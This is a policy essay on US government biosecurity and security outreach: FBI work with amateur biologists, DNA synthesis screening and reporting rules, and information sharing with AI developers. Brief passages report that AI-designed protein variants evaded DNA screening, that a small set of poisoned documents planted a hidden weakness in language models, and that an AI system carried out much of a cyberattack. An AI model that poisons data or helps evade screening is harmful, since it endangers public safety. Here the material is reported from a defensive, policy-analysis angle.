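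Jason Bobe and Mackenzie Cowell founded DIYbio, a group for amateur biologists, which began meeting in Boston in 2008. That year Berger invited the FBI's bioterrorism prevention team to speak at a meeting on global health security, and soon afterwards the FBI asked AAAS to help with its own meeting. That conference, "Building Bridges Around Building Genomes", took place in San Francisco in August 2009, and Bobe spoke there to officials, academics and people from industry.

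In Upworthy Science's *Meet the Scientists on the Frontlines of Protecting Humanity*, synthetic biologist Jean Peccoud said he was "mostly scared" when the FBI's invitation arrived and wondered what he had done to get on a watch list. He went, and later organised an intensive course on synthetic biology for FBI personnel, which is described in Colorado State University's *FBI gets synthetic biology crash course at CSU*.

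The FBI also co-sponsored the 2009 iGEM competition, in which student teams design biological systems and try to make them work in living cells. Ellen Jorgensen, later president of the New York community laboratory Genspace, first met FBI agents there. She knew about Kurtz and was "very wary", but You impressed her. She introduced herself to the WMD Coordinator from Boston, who arranged for her to meet Pat O'Brien, the Coordinator in New York. When Genspace opened its laboratory in a former bank building in Brooklyn in December 2010, a senior agent from the New York office came to the reception. In Boston, the local Coordinator began attending DIYbio's meetings regularly.

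Jorgensen's story is the best evidence that the introductions worked, because she names the people involved and shows how one introduction led to the next. Her story also raises doubt about how freely the amateurs took part. She told Lempinen that if Genspace was to thrive in New York after September 11, "we had better be proactive in reaching out to the FBI". Nobody had threatened her, but she did not think she could safely ignore the FBI. In return, the FBI helped Genspace in its dealings with the local fire and health authorities.

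The fullest account of these early years is Lempinen's article, a news release from AAAS. It reports a "dramatic calming effect" on all sides, but AAAS was the FBI's partner in the outreach. According to the Association of American Universities (AAU), the FBI hired AAAS to hold a series of meetings with researchers. Lempinen acknowledges that not all amateurs or professional scientists reacted well.

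### Walnut Creek

In June 2012 the FBI held its first international workshop for amateur biologists in Walnut Creek, California. More than 30 people came, including members of groups in Copenhagen, Manchester, New York and Paris. *Becoming biohackers* (Charisius, Friebe and Karberg, 2013), a BBC article by three German journalists who had spent nearly two years doing home experiments and attended the workshop, describes the event. The host, Nathaniel Head, an FBI agent with a degree in microbiology, flattered the guests by calling them innovators and told them plainly that the FBI wanted to be able to tell harmless hobbyists from potential terrorists.

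The agents asked the biologists to run a kind of neighbourhood watch. In one session they described an invented biohacker named Deb, who sneaked castor beans, the source of the poison ricin, into a community laboratory and got into heated political arguments there. An agent asked the audience whether they would report her, and the FBI's answer was that they should. On the next slide, Deb had left to work secretly at home, the police had arrested her, and newspapers were calling her a member of the biohacking community. Head said no when someone asked whether the FBI had ever investigated, or even heard of, a real case like Deb's.

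The exercise was useful because it gave people a concrete case to argue about before they faced a real one. But the agents had combined castor beans in a laboratory, which are reasonable to ask about, with political anger, so a member who learned from Deb's story might start to treat strong opinions as a warning sign.

At a session led by Joseph Jackson of BioCurious, a community laboratory in Silicon Valley, one participant asked why the FBI took so much interest in a few hundred amateurs when tens of thousands of people were taking doctorates in biology. According to a rough transcript, Head replied that agents had also visited about 20 universities, but had met "a huge wall" of academics who did not want the FBI in the room. He said the FBI valued its relationship with the amateurs because it already existed. The FBI therefore gave the amateurs attention partly because they were willing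 to talk, which is a poor guide to where the danger lies.

The amateurs were still only a small part of the FBI's audience. The S3 Newsletter (2012), a government bulletin, lists researchers in industry and universities, public health officials, emergency managers and others among the people the biological unit was trying to reach. A participant from a company that made DNA to order said the company was in daily or weekly contact with law enforcement because the risk in its business was so much higher.

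### What the FBI learned

Edward You's favourite example is a warning from a student synthetic biology team. The students told him that people could now engineer baker's yeast to produce the precursors of medicines, and that a drug cartel might use the same approach to make opioids. Anyone who got hold of such a yeast could in principle grow it at home in a beer fermenter with some sugar.

The FBI's biological unit had focused on terrorists and germs, but You told CTC that cases like the yeast had forced it to consider profit-seeking criminals as well. People outside the FBI prompted this real change in outlook. The timing of their warning is less clear. You told Issues that it came years before the technology was commercially viable, but gave no date. In the CTC interview, in about 2017, he said that a research group had modified yeast to make opioid products about two years earlier, and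 did not mention the students. They gave the FBI a head start if they spoke to him before that work became public. Otherwise, they explained research that was already public, which was useful but which the FBI could have learned about from a good journal. You also did not describe anything that the FBI or the drug authorities did as a result. The safeguards he mentioned, such as designing the final product to be less addictive, were ideas that scientists were starting to consider.

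Much the same is true of gene editing. The scientists' warning came more than two years before the CTC interview, so it must date from about 2014, when the editing tool CRISPR was already coming to public attention. The FBI may have heard about the security worries sooner from the scientists than from the newspapers, but probably not much sooner. You credited the warning to the scientific community in general, so it is not clear that amateurs had any part in it.

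In Motherboard's *Why Is The FBI Reaching Out To Student Bioengineers?*, Megan Palmer of Stanford said that iGEM students, working with the FBI, had also helped biotech companies find weaknesses that might let a terrorist obtain materials. This is the most practical result on record, because companies can fix weaknesses they know about. Palmer did not name the companies or say whether they had done so. She was also not a disinterested source, since the FBI had helped support fellowships in a programme she directed.

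The channel yielded no known plots. An FBI spokeswoman told Charisius and colleagues that there was nothing criminal about the amateurs' activities and that no laboratory had had to close. Several years later, You still reported "no identified threats". He told CTC that the amateurs had given the FBI information about where the technology was going.

### Did the FBI bring about the codes of ethics?

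In 2011 amateur biologists in North America and Europe drafted codes of ethics, and Edward You has claimed some of the credit. He told CTC that the amateurs had developed a sense of civic responsibility through the FBI's engagement and had then written an international code. When Issues asked whether he had been involved, he said "indirectly". In that interview he said participants at an international meeting were so impressed by the FBI that they went home, introduced themselves to their own police and decided on their own to write a US and an international code.

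The dates do not fit, because the codes came before the first international workshop, which was held at Walnut Creek in June 2012. *DIY-Bio*, an article on the ethics of the movement, reports that participants at congresses in the two regions drafted the codes in 2011. According to Lempinen, by April 1, 2011, DIYbio already had a project on codes of conduct with the Woodrow Wilson International Center for Scholars, a Washington research institute, funded by the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation.

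The FBI could still have had some influence through its earlier meetings. The San Francisco conference took place well before the codes, and Lempinen wrote that DIYbio was getting guidance from the FBI and AAAS, among others, as it worked on its standards. In a 2010 talk, FBI agent You had also given amateurs a strong reason to regulate themselves, saying that restrictive laws might not be needed if they could show policymakers that they were dealing with safety and security. He urged them to contact their representatives in Congress about bills that could harm their work.

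But the amateurs had their own reasons to publish a code. Newspapers had been suggesting that they would make anthrax at home, and a code was an obvious way to respond. Some of the strictest proposals came from Germany, where Rüdiger Trojok and Lisa Thalheim wanted moratoria on certain experiments, a registration system and voluntary inspections of one another's laboratories. When they presented their ideas in London in 2011, some of the audience found them too restrictive. Trojok was also one of the FBI's harshest critics, so he is unlikely to have wanted rules because the FBI encouraged them. The project would most likely have gone ahead without the FBI's encouragement.

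### Was it surveillance?

Trojok told Charisius and colleagues that asking biohackers to report one another reminded him of the Stasi, the East German secret police. He also said the FBI had no standing in the matter because biohacking was "a civilian business". Wolinsky still found such suspicion in Europe in 2016, but not everyone there shared it. A member of MadLab, a community space in Manchester, began a 2012 Guardian account of the trip, *Manchester's MadLab spends time with the FBI*, by saying that the lab was used to unusual requests.

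The Europeans had a practical objection as well as a political one. An American who took the FBI's advice could call a Coordinator who knew what a community laboratory was. Edward You acknowledged to CTC that police forces abroad had no equivalent post, and said the FBI was trying to help foreign partners create one. He told Issues that when some foreign participants went home and introduced themselves to the police, the officers wanted to know who on earth they were and what they were doing. He meant the story to reflect well on the FBI, but it also shows why a European might have preferred not to contact the police.

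Michael Scroggins, a researcher who attended the Walnut Creek meeting, made a broader criticism in *DIYbio and the "New FBI"*. He described agents standing up to testify, almost as if in church, that they belonged to a "new FBI" and not the old one that broke down doors. He thought the new FBI was an intelligence organisation, which gathered and classified information according to the threats it expected, and he saw its friendliness as a way of collecting information.

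Edward You had responded to a similar worry in 2010 by telling amateurs that the FBI was not there "to keep tabs on" them. The spokeswoman who talked to the German journalists said that no biohacker laboratory was under surveillance or investigation. No one has produced evidence that the FBI secretly monitored the people it invited. Cowell, who dealt with the FBI from the start, thought the Boston Coordinator's presence at meetings was mostly a good thing, but he admitted to "a shadow of it feeling sinister".

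Even so, Scroggins was largely right about the purpose. Head told the Walnut Creek meeting that the FBI wanted to know what was out there, and compared this to knowing about every nuclear power plant and holder of dangerous chemicals in an agent's area. The DOJ Office of the Inspector General described the Coordinators' work in the same way. In its diagram of the intended system, a Coordinator conducts outreach, gathers information on organisations in the area and then reassesses the threats with intelligence analysts. The auditors complained that the FBI did too little of this.

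The disagreement is partly about what counts as surveillance. There is no sign here that the FBI secretly watched individuals. But if surveillance includes an agent getting to know a community so that the FBI knows who is in it and what they can do, the outreach was surveillance by design, and You's assurance was too strong. The agents were open about who they were, and a community can reasonably accept such an arrangement if its members understand that what they say to a friendly Coordinator may end up in an intelligence assessment.

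### Were the amateurs worth worrying about?

In 2012 Michael Osterholm, a member of the US government's biosecurity advisory board, worried that amateurs might take making a killer virus in the garage as a personal challenge. In *Synthetic Biology and Biosecurity*, Jefferson, Lentzos and Marris (2014) argued that such fears rested on a mistaken idea of how people learn to do biology. They said that written instructions and cheap DNA are not enough, because much of the work depends on tacit knowledge, the skills that people learn by practice and cannot fully write down. MadLab's members found that the hardest part of one standard procedure was loading samples into a gel with a micropipette, and the more experienced members said this had taken weeks to learn. Student teams at iGEM had to repeat failed experiments many times, even with professors' help.

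Jefferson and colleagues also pointed out that trained biologists usually did the more sophisticated experiments in community laboratories. BioCurious made everyone who did laboratory work there take a safety course, and a committee reviewed requests to use organisms not on an approved list, so a terrorist would find it easier to work elsewhere. The Wilson Center's Synthetic Biology Project similarly argued that fears about amateurs came from speculation, since almost nobody had surveyed their abilities. The project was sympathetic to the amateurs and had helped write their code, but it was right about the lack of data.

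Past attacks also support the critics' case. The FBI's suspect in the anthrax letters was an Army scientist with a top-secret clearance, and You said the FBI was still dealing with the aftermath of that case when he arrived at headquarters. If the FBI had judged only by past attacks, it would have spent its time on government and university laboratories. Eckard Wimmer, who led the team that first built poliovirus from synthetic DNA, told the German journalists that anyone who wanted to cause havoc could do it by far simpler means, such as extracting ricin from castor beans.

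Edward You accepted much of this. He told CTC that the amateurs had limited capabilities, but he thought that cheaper and better tools could change that quickly, and that it was best to build a relationship before then. He also worried that outsiders might steal the amateurs' technology or recruit someone on their staff. The argument is good as long as contact takes little effort and carries little risk. A Coordinator can easily attend an occasional meeting, and the amateurs had few trade secrets to lose by talking, unlike the AI companies that agencies approached later. The argument is a weaker justification for telling the public that garage biologists are a serious threat, which was the claim Jefferson and colleagues were mainly attacking.

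### What remains of the programme

Edward You moved away from outreach some years before he left the FBI. In late 2019 he went to the Department of Health and Human Services, where he helped protect the development and distribution of Covid vaccines, and then to the Office of the Director of National Intelligence. He spent his last year at the FBI on a counterintelligence task force and now runs a consultancy.

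His concerns had changed as well. By the time he spoke at DEF CON, a large hackers' conference with a section for biohackers, he was talking about the value of people's genetic and medical data and the risk that a foreign government would exploit it. The audience responded warmly, and one person offered to hack the foreigners back. He told Issues in Science and Technology that his nightmare was now that America would depend on China for its medicines. Amateurs who had joined the FBI's network to watch for ricin might not have expected it to be drawn into economic competition between states.

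The Coordinators are apparently still in place. In the same interview, recorded about five months after he retired, You spoke of them in the present tense, with at least one in every field office, and said that his former colleagues were carrying on the mission. He did not say how many Coordinators still visit community laboratories, or whether the FBI still sponsors iGEM. The Inspector General's audit is now 17 years old. At Walnut Creek, Head had traced the relationship with the amateurs to iGEM and to You personally, and You did not say who, if anyone, had taken over his part in it.

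## DNA synthesis companies and the reporting of suspicious orders

A biologist who needs a gene can send its sequence to a DNA synthesis company and receive the DNA by post. Someone who could not lawfully obtain a dangerous virus might try to order its genes in the same way. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) reports that researchers built poliovirus from synthetic DNA in 2002, and that private developers had written software for checking orders by the middle of the decade. Companies could choose whether to use it. In 2005, New Scientist asked 16 companies about screening. Of the 12 that replied, only five said they checked every sequence (*Your bioweapon is in the mail*, 2005).

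### A piece of smallpox in the post

In May 2006 James Randerson, a science journalist at the Guardian, emailed Drew Endy, a biologist at MIT, about a planned article, and they discussed whether Randerson could show that anyone could buy the DNA of a human pathogen by mail order (Randerson and Endy, 2006). Randerson then ordered 78 letters of a smallpox gene from VH Bio, a supplier in the north of England. The sample had three small changes to make it harmless (Trend, *Deadly viruses can be assembled with purchases over the Internet*, 2006).

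According to The Guardian, the order gave an invented company name, a mobile number and a free email address. VH Bio rang to ask whether the delivery address was a home. Randerson said that his company was moving offices, and the DNA arrived at a flat in north London. Morton reported in *Newspaper investigation highlights bioterror fears* (2006) that VH Bio had not run the sequence through screening software. According to Down To Earth's *DNA sequences of smallpox and other pathogens available online* (2006), VH Bio's chairman, Alan Volkers, explained that the company did not usually screen orders of fewer than 100 letters.

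Randerson had bought only about 0.04% of the smallpox genome, which has 185,000 letters. Volkers told The Register (2006) that the chances of making smallpox from the sample were "infinitesimal". Carlson (2006), in *Comments on Mail Ordering Smallpox Genes*, thought the story was poorly reported and added little to the debate. The critics were right that this sample posed little danger, but the order showed that a seller could have doubts about a customer and still never check what he was buying.

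### The consortium and the 2010 guidance

The FBI began approaching companies and scientists in about 2007. The government still had no guidance for DNA synthesis companies, according to The Scientist's *Biotechs Bolster Biosecurity to Safeguard the Future of Nucleic Acid Sequencing*, and in 2009 leading firms formed the International Gene Synthesis Consortium to regulate themselves. Members must follow a common screening protocol, which includes checking orders against a shared database of regulated pathogens, according to IFP's *Preventing the Misuse of DNA Synthesis*.

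The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) published draft guidance in November 2009 and the final version, *Screening Framework Guidance for Providers of Synthetic Double-Stranded DNA*, in October 2010. The guidance was voluntary, but it also reminded companies of existing laws on exports and dangerous pathogens.

HHS received 22 responses to the draft and learned from them that some of its assumptions about the business were wrong. It had proposed screening only orders of at least 200 base pairs, but dropped the limit after commenters pointed out that most companies already screened every order of double-stranded DNA. It also deleted unusually large or repeated orders from its list of warning signs, because customers routinely placed such orders.

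HHS was less willing to change how companies should compare sequences. Some commenters thought its method was weaker than the one certain companies already used. The department kept its method because it wanted a test that every company could apply in the same way, but it left companies free to do more. The guidance therefore set a minimum that was, in some respects, below the industry's best practice.

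### From the order to the FBI

The guidance made the FBI's WMD Coordinators the contact for orders that a company could not clear by itself. The bureau called its arrangement with the industry the "Synthetic Biology Tripwire Initiative", a name that appears in So (2013), in *Synthetic Biology and National Security*, a set of FBI slides. It was meant to work like this:

1. A customer places an order. The company records who is buying, where the DNA is going and which institution the buyer belongs to.
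2. The company checks the buyer against government lists of banned and sanctioned parties. It also looks for warning signs, such as evasiveness about identity or a request to mislabel the package. Software compares the sequence with a public database.
3. The company flags the order if something about the buyer looks wrong, or if the closest match to the sequence is a pathogen or toxin on the government's control lists.
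4. Staff ask what the DNA is for and confirm the answer with the buyer's supervisor or biosafety officer. A buyer with no institution can offer publications or references.
5. If doubts remain, or the buyer turns out to have no legitimate need, the company calls the WMD Coordinator at the nearest FBI field office. Some problems with foreign orders go to the Commerce Department.
6. The FBI assesses the case, consults other agencies and opens an investigation if it sees grounds for one.
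7. The FBI passes information back to the company.

A flagged order may be legitimate, since people who study dangerous pathogens, or train others to detect them, have good reason to order such sequences. The company can usually confirm this in step 4 without notifying the government.

The last step is the least certain. It comes from Edward You's account in *FBI vs. WMD, Part II*, while So's diagram of the process ends at the FBI's assessment. A company with a customer waiting needs an answer from the FBI, but the guidance set no deadline for one.

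The guidance also asked companies to keep records of orders and flags for at least eight years. HHS chose that period because it is how long prosecutors have to charge someone with possessing a biological agent without a good reason. The guidance did not require companies to report suspicious orders, but the records would be available if investigators later obtained a warrant.

There seem to be no published counts of how many orders the industry has flagged, how many it has referred to the FBI or how many referrals led to an investigation. Edward You called the programme "very successful" in 2012 and said companies were happy to have somewhere to report, but he gave no figures. William So's slides have none either. The closest is the DNA company's remark at Walnut Creek about daily or weekly contact with law enforcement. If that was typical, companies and law enforcement spoke often, but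 outsiders can't tell whether they were discussing real threats or innocent mistakes. It would help a good deal if the FBI published yearly totals, which it could do without naming customers.

So the companies do well on the first of the four questions, whether they know whom to call. As with the amateur biologists, there is little evidence on whether warnings came earlier or the FBI responded faster.

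### The cost of screening

A DNA company that screens orders carefully can lose business, whereas amateur biologists lost little by talking to the FBI. Gammack, whose own company sells synthetic DNA, explains in *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System* that screening is expensive, delays some orders and occasionally means turning a customer away. A competitor that skips screening may win the order. The consortium can ask its members to behave well but has no power over companies that never join.

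Gammack has an obvious interest in the binding rules he wants, because they would impose on his rivals a cost his company already bears. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, lists industry support among the reasons that legislation has gained momentum, but also warns of regulatory capture, in which companies shape the rules in their own favor. Still, Gammack's argument doesn't depend on his motives, because voluntary screening does put the careful company at a disadvantage.

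Screening also protects less than the share of companies taking part might suggest. In *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, an article from the biosecurity funder Sentinel Bio, Monrad and colleagues (2026) hope that more than 80% of companies will be screening both orders and customers by 2030. If exactly 80% did, a buyer who tried four companies at random would have a 59% chance of finding at least one that didn't (1 − 0.8^4). Reporting therefore matters as well as refusal, because a refused buyer can try the next seller, whereas a call to the FBI might stop him before he succeeds.

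Companies could warn one another directly, but customer lists are valuable and private. In 2010, commenters asked HHS for a common list of approved customers. The department refused, partly because companies would have had to share their own lists. Fifteen years later, the Trump administration's AI Action Plan still called for a way for these companies to share data, according to CSIS's *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism*.

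### The rules in late 2026

HHS (2023) revised the voluntary guidance, and in April 2024 the White House used federal research funding to put pressure on sellers. Its framework, which ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* summarises, required researchers with federal life sciences grants to buy from suppliers that screened. The WMD Coordinator was still a contact for suspicious orders, according to Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Manufacturers* (2024).

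In May 2025 an executive order directed agencies to revise or replace the framework, and companies were unsure for the next year and a half what would follow. A stricter standard was due on October 13, 2026, requiring them to detect sequences with dangerous functions, whether or not they resembled anything on a government list. Eleven days before that date, Ram (2026) reported in *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook* that the promised instructions had still not appeared.

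The replacement policy came out on November 5, 2026, 15 months late. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains that people with federal life sciences funding must buy synthetic DNA and benchtop synthesizers (machines that make DNA in the buyer's laboratory) from certified suppliers. Those suppliers must verify their customers and screen every order of 50 letters or more, using a screener that NIST has tested. An institution that breaches the policy can lose its funding immediately and be barred from receiving more for up to five years. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

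Under the 2010 guidance, a company investigated a suspicious order first and called the FBI only if it still had doubts. Now the screeners will report flagged orders directly to federal authorities such as the FBI, while suppliers report concerns they can't resolve. For suppliers that want federally funded customers, reporting is no longer informal. The FBI should get more reports, and get them sooner, but many will be about harmless orders. The reports will help only if the FBI has analysts to read them, which the 2009 audit gave reason to doubt.

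*美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese summary of reporting by Science, includes mixed reactions from three biologists to the new US rules on synthetic DNA. Endy, now at Stanford, who had corresponded with Randerson 20 years earlier, called the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress but doubted that NIST would get enough money to do its part. Kevin Esvelt of MIT welcomed the policy but thought the 50-letter minimum left a gap. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins pointed out that the policy did not cover the many benchtop machines already in use.

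The policy's largest gap is that it covers only federally funded buyers. A certified supplier would have to screen an order as long as Randerson's 78 letters. But a private American buyer using an invented company could still order from a seller outside the scheme, and no federal rule would require that seller to screen the order.

Closing this gap would require a law. A Senate bill introduced in January 2026 would direct the Commerce Department to require screening of orders and customers, according to Mondaq's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework*, and the House has its own bill. In June, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI joined DNA manufacturers in an open letter calling for mandatory screening, according to FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). In November, NTI was still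 urging Congress to merge the two bills and pass the combined bill early in its next term.

### A weakness disclosed in private

The reporting path was designed for suspicious customers, but in October 2023 researchers at Microsoft found that AI protein design tools could produce altered versions of a toxin that the screening software did not recognise.

Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, was preparing for an AI safety workshop at the University of Washington with his colleague Bruce Wittmann and the university's David Baker. They sent test sequences to four DNA synthesis companies, and nearly all of the sequences passed the screening, according to The Tech (2025), MIT's student newspaper. At the workshop they met Greg McKelvey, then the National Security Council's biosecurity lead, who held up their paper and told them they probably shouldn't distribute it. Horvitz's *The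 Paraphrase Project* lists an internal report on the work dated October 27, 2023.

Microsoft then worked privately with companies that made or used screening software, including Integrated DNA Technologies, a large seller of synthetic DNA. They updated the software before the weakness became public. Wittmann, Alexanian, Bartling and colleagues published the finding in *Science* on October 2, 2025, about 23 months after the internal report, in a paper titled *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*.

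After the update, the tools caught 97% of the sequences judged most dangerous, according to Donlon, writing in the trade press. Before it, the tools had caught almost nothing in the first trial at the four companies, and Microsoft's summary of the later study says that thousands of variants got through. These figures come from different tests, so they don't measure the improvement exactly. The sequences were also computer predictions, and it is unclear how many of the proteins would have worked.

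Even with those reservations, this is better evidence of changed practice than anything in the FBI's work with amateurs. The record includes the dates of discovery and publication, the name of an official who was told early, and a measured result after the repair. Disclosure was also easier because Microsoft was not selling DNA and the weakness affected competing companies alike, so none of them could gain much by withholding it from the others. An AI developer that finds a flaw in its own model has more to lose by sharing it.

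Secrecy worked better here than with DES, whose critics could not check IBM's defences until others rediscovered the attack. The Microsoft group kept the problem secret while companies made repairs, then published its work so other scientists could examine the claim. One expert quoted by the Science Media Centre was glad the group had caught the problem early, but thought it would be much harder to predict dangerous proteins that nobody had yet designed.

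The repair may not last. By November 2026, Monrad and colleagues were warning that AI agents might make many current screening methods inadequate without further patches. Under the new policy, NIST is supposed to test screeners and suppliers by trying to get past them. If NIST has enough funding, this government laboratory may be the first to find the next weakness.

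## Threat briefings, exercises and information sharing with AI companies

Companies that defend computer networks have shared the technical traces attackers leave behind, such as server addresses, with competitors and the government since the late 1990s. Most of their reports are about these traces, and they report much more often than DNA companies, which usually call the FBI about a single customer. When US agencies turned to AI developers in 2023, they mostly offered the same briefings, exercises and reporting channels they already gave banks and power companies.

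### How a warning travels

Much of this sharing goes through information sharing and analysis centres (ISACs), which are usually nonprofits through which the companies in one industry pool what they know about attacks. The space industry has had one since 2019, according to congressional testimony by its chairman, Visner (2026). AT&T and seven other communications companies set up another in May 2026 because each could see only the attacks on its own network. ExecutiveBiz's *AT&T, Seven Others Establish C2 ISAC Cyber Group* (2026) reports that the companies' security chiefs form the board and the executive director has held senior posts at CISA and the FBI.

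Suppose that hackers lure an AI company's engineers to a fake login page. A report about it would typically travel like this:

1. The company's security team records the page's address, the server behind it and any malicious file.
2. The team removes personal information that has nothing to do with the threat. The engineer's name comes out and the server's address stays in.
3. It labels the report to show how far recipients may pass it on. The usual labels are colours, from red (only the people who received it) to clear (anyone).
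4. Analysts at the centre compare the report with others and warn the members, normally without naming the victim.
5. Members block the server and search their own records for earlier contact with it. The centre may also tell CISA, which can warn other industries and add what the government knows about the attackers.

A company is more likely to admit to a break-in if its customers won't hear about it. But anonymity is harder to preserve among frontier AI developers because there are few of them. A report that describes an unusual model may reveal who sent it.

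### Briefings and warnings

In 2023 Anne Neuberger, a senior White House official for cybersecurity, disclosed that the government had given leading AI firms defensive briefings. According to CyberScoop's *FBI warns of broad AI threats facing tech companies and the public*, she linked the briefings to the firms' move away from open-source models. Companies that keep their models private have more to protect from theft than companies that publish them. Neuberger did not name the firms or describe what officials told them.

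The same article covers a call in which FBI officials warned reporters that foreign states were trying to acquire American AI. Some of the methods they described were illegal, but others, such as investing in a company or offering its researchers better-paid jobs, could be lawful. Briefings are most useful for the lawful methods, because a company has no crime to report and may not know who is behind an investor. The officials also warned about misuse, including fraud, extortion with fabricated images, and attempts to refine instructions for explosives. They said the bureau had a "productive and ongoing relationship" with AI companies.

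In September 2023 the NSA announced an AI Security Center to help protect American AI systems from foreign theft and tampering. It was placed within the part of the agency that already worked with defence contractors. In April 2024 the center published advice on running AI systems securely, together with CISA, the FBI and allied agencies. AI companies thus had an office at the NSA to call within a year of ChatGPT's release, which academic cryptographers in the 1970s did not have.

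The FBI argued for early contact in August 2024, when it invited technology companies to its headquarters for a conversation recorded by the Washington AI Network (2024). Bryan Vorndran, who ran the Cyber Division, asked them to imagine a start-up that finds Russian agents using its AI to write deceptive emails. He asked whether its managers would rather already have a contact they trusted or have to start looking for one. He said the bureau had dealt with companies of both kinds, and that starting from nothing was "a challenge".

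Jonathan Lenzner, the director's chief of staff, added that when the FBI managed to prevent an attack or limit the damage, it had more often than not known the company beforehand. This is evidence that early contact helps, but it probably overstates the effect, because companies that get to know the FBI in advance are also likely to have larger security teams and better records, which would help them in an attack anyway. Lenzner also said the FBI wanted a reasonable way to obtain information from companies "with lawful process", so the same contact might later bring a court order.

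### Two exercises and a playbook

CISA went beyond briefings and rehearsed incidents with the companies through its Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative, in which the agency and companies plan their defences together. In June 2024 more than 50 specialists from government and industry met at Microsoft's offices in Reston, Virginia, for a four-hour tabletop exercise. They talked through an invented cyberattack involving an AI system and had to work out who would tell whom. In September a second group met at the San Francisco headquarters of Scale AI, which supplies training data to AI developers, to rehearse an imaginary incident in financial services.

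CISA used the exercises to write and refine a collaboration playbook, which it published in January 2025 with contributions from about 150 specialists. It does not seem to have published an account of what went wrong in either exercise. Such an account would have been useful, because exercises are one of the few ways to time a response without waiting for a real attack. For example, if participants had needed three hours to find the right contact in June and ten minutes in September, that would have been good evidence that the work was helping.

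The playbook has a checklist for companies reporting an incident. The company describes what happened, how it found out and which models and systems the attack affected. It adds technical evidence, such as server addresses, logs or the attacker's prompts, and explains what it has done so far, what help it wants and how widely CISA may share the report. Few companies will know all this in the first hours, so the playbook encourages them to report early and fill in the gaps later.

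CISA may compare the report with others, warn likely victims, publish an advisory or help the makers of affected software fix it. The playbook is voluntary on both sides. A company has no duty to report, and CISA does not promise to reply by any particular time.

The playbook's larger limitation is that it deals with attacks on the security of AI systems and leaves aside wider questions of AI safety. It clearly covers a hacker who steals a model, but largely excludes a customer who pays for an ordinary account and asks the model how to make a nerve agent, because he has not broken into anything. Yet attempts of this kind are what AI developers are best placed to see.

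### The law behind the sharing

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 removes much of the legal risk a company takes when it reports an attack. Perkins Coie's *President Trump Approves Short-Term Renewal Of CISA 2015* (2025) explains that the Act shields companies from liability for sharing, such as lawsuits from customers over their data. It also exempts competitors from antitrust law when they exchange cybersecurity information, and prevents journalists and others from obtaining companies' reports through public records requests. Companies keep trade secret protection and legal privilege for the documents they share, and federal agencies face limits on how they may use what they receive.

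These protections apply to "cyber threat indicators" and "defensive measures", terms that fit a malicious server address much better than other things AI companies might want to share. If one developer tells another that a customer has been asking about pathogens, the message may not describe a cyber threat. If several developers discuss a dangerous new capability and then all delay their products, a lawyer might worry that competitors were agreeing to hold back supply. The developers might well win such a case, but a cautious legal department could still prevent the discussion.

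The Act reached its ten-year limit and expired on September 30, 2025, just before a federal shutdown. Congress revived it on November 12 until January 30, 2026, when it lapsed again for a few days. The president signed another extension on February 3. Wiley Rein's *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September* (2026) describes the February extension as retroactive to the first expiry, which should reassure companies that had kept sharing in the meantime. Congress has since extended the Act to December 11, 2026.

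The obstacle to a longer renewal is in the Senate. Rand Paul, who chairs the committee responsible for the Act, wants any renewal to address his concerns about free speech, according to Federal News Network's *CR extends cyber info sharing law through December* (2026). The House has put an extension through 2035 into its annual defence bill, and 35 business associations asked congressional leaders in a November 1 letter to keep it. But MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension* (2026) reported that the Senate had not begun debating its own version of the bill, after a vote to start failed in July. The House text would add a definition of AI to the Act, but it is still about cybersecurity, so it would probably not settle how a report about pathogens should be handled.

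Industry groups told Congress in July 2026 that another lapse in the threat data sharing law would endanger the Treasury's new clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities. But Computer Weekly's *US punts renewal of threat data sharing law to September* (2026) found that the six-week lapse in 2025 seemed to have had little effect on sharing. Both could be right. Companies with established partners can carry on for six weeks if they expect Congress to renew the law, but an AI developer deciding whether to start sharing has to ask its lawyers about a law that Congress has renewed only for months at a time since it first expired in 2025.

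### The missing AI centre

In July 2025 the Trump administration's AI Action Plan called for the Department of Homeland Security to set up an information sharing and analysis centre (ISAC) for AI, working with CAISI and the White House's cyber director. Seven months later, Nick Andersen, a senior CISA official, told an industry conference that the government wanted "to get that relationship right", according to Cybersecurity Dive. Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* (2026) reported that he called the work an "ongoing policy dialogue" and knew of no completion date. There has since been no public sign that the centre has opened.

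The delay matters because the administration has chosen to rely on voluntary sharing. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2026), a Washington research institute, illustrates this with a cyberattack in which an AI system did most of the work under human supervision. Anthropic discovered the attack through its own monitoring, so the government would have depended on Anthropic to tell it, and other developers would have depended on Anthropic or the government to tell them.

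Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, want the centre for a different reason. They worry that a foreign state might secretly tamper with a model's training data so that the model later works against its users. They cite an Anthropic study which found that 250 malicious documents were enough to plant a hidden weakness in models of very different sizes. A developer might dismiss a few strange documents as junk when an intelligence agency could have recognised who planted them. Banerjee and Aarne therefore propose that developers and security agencies share threat information with each other.

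Companies have also arranged to share information with each other. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined the following year. In March 2025 the forum announced that all its members had signed an agreement to share information about flaws in models and their safeguards, threats such as attempted theft or misuse, and new capabilities that could cause serious harm. The agreement covers more than CISA's playbook and is closer to what developers know.

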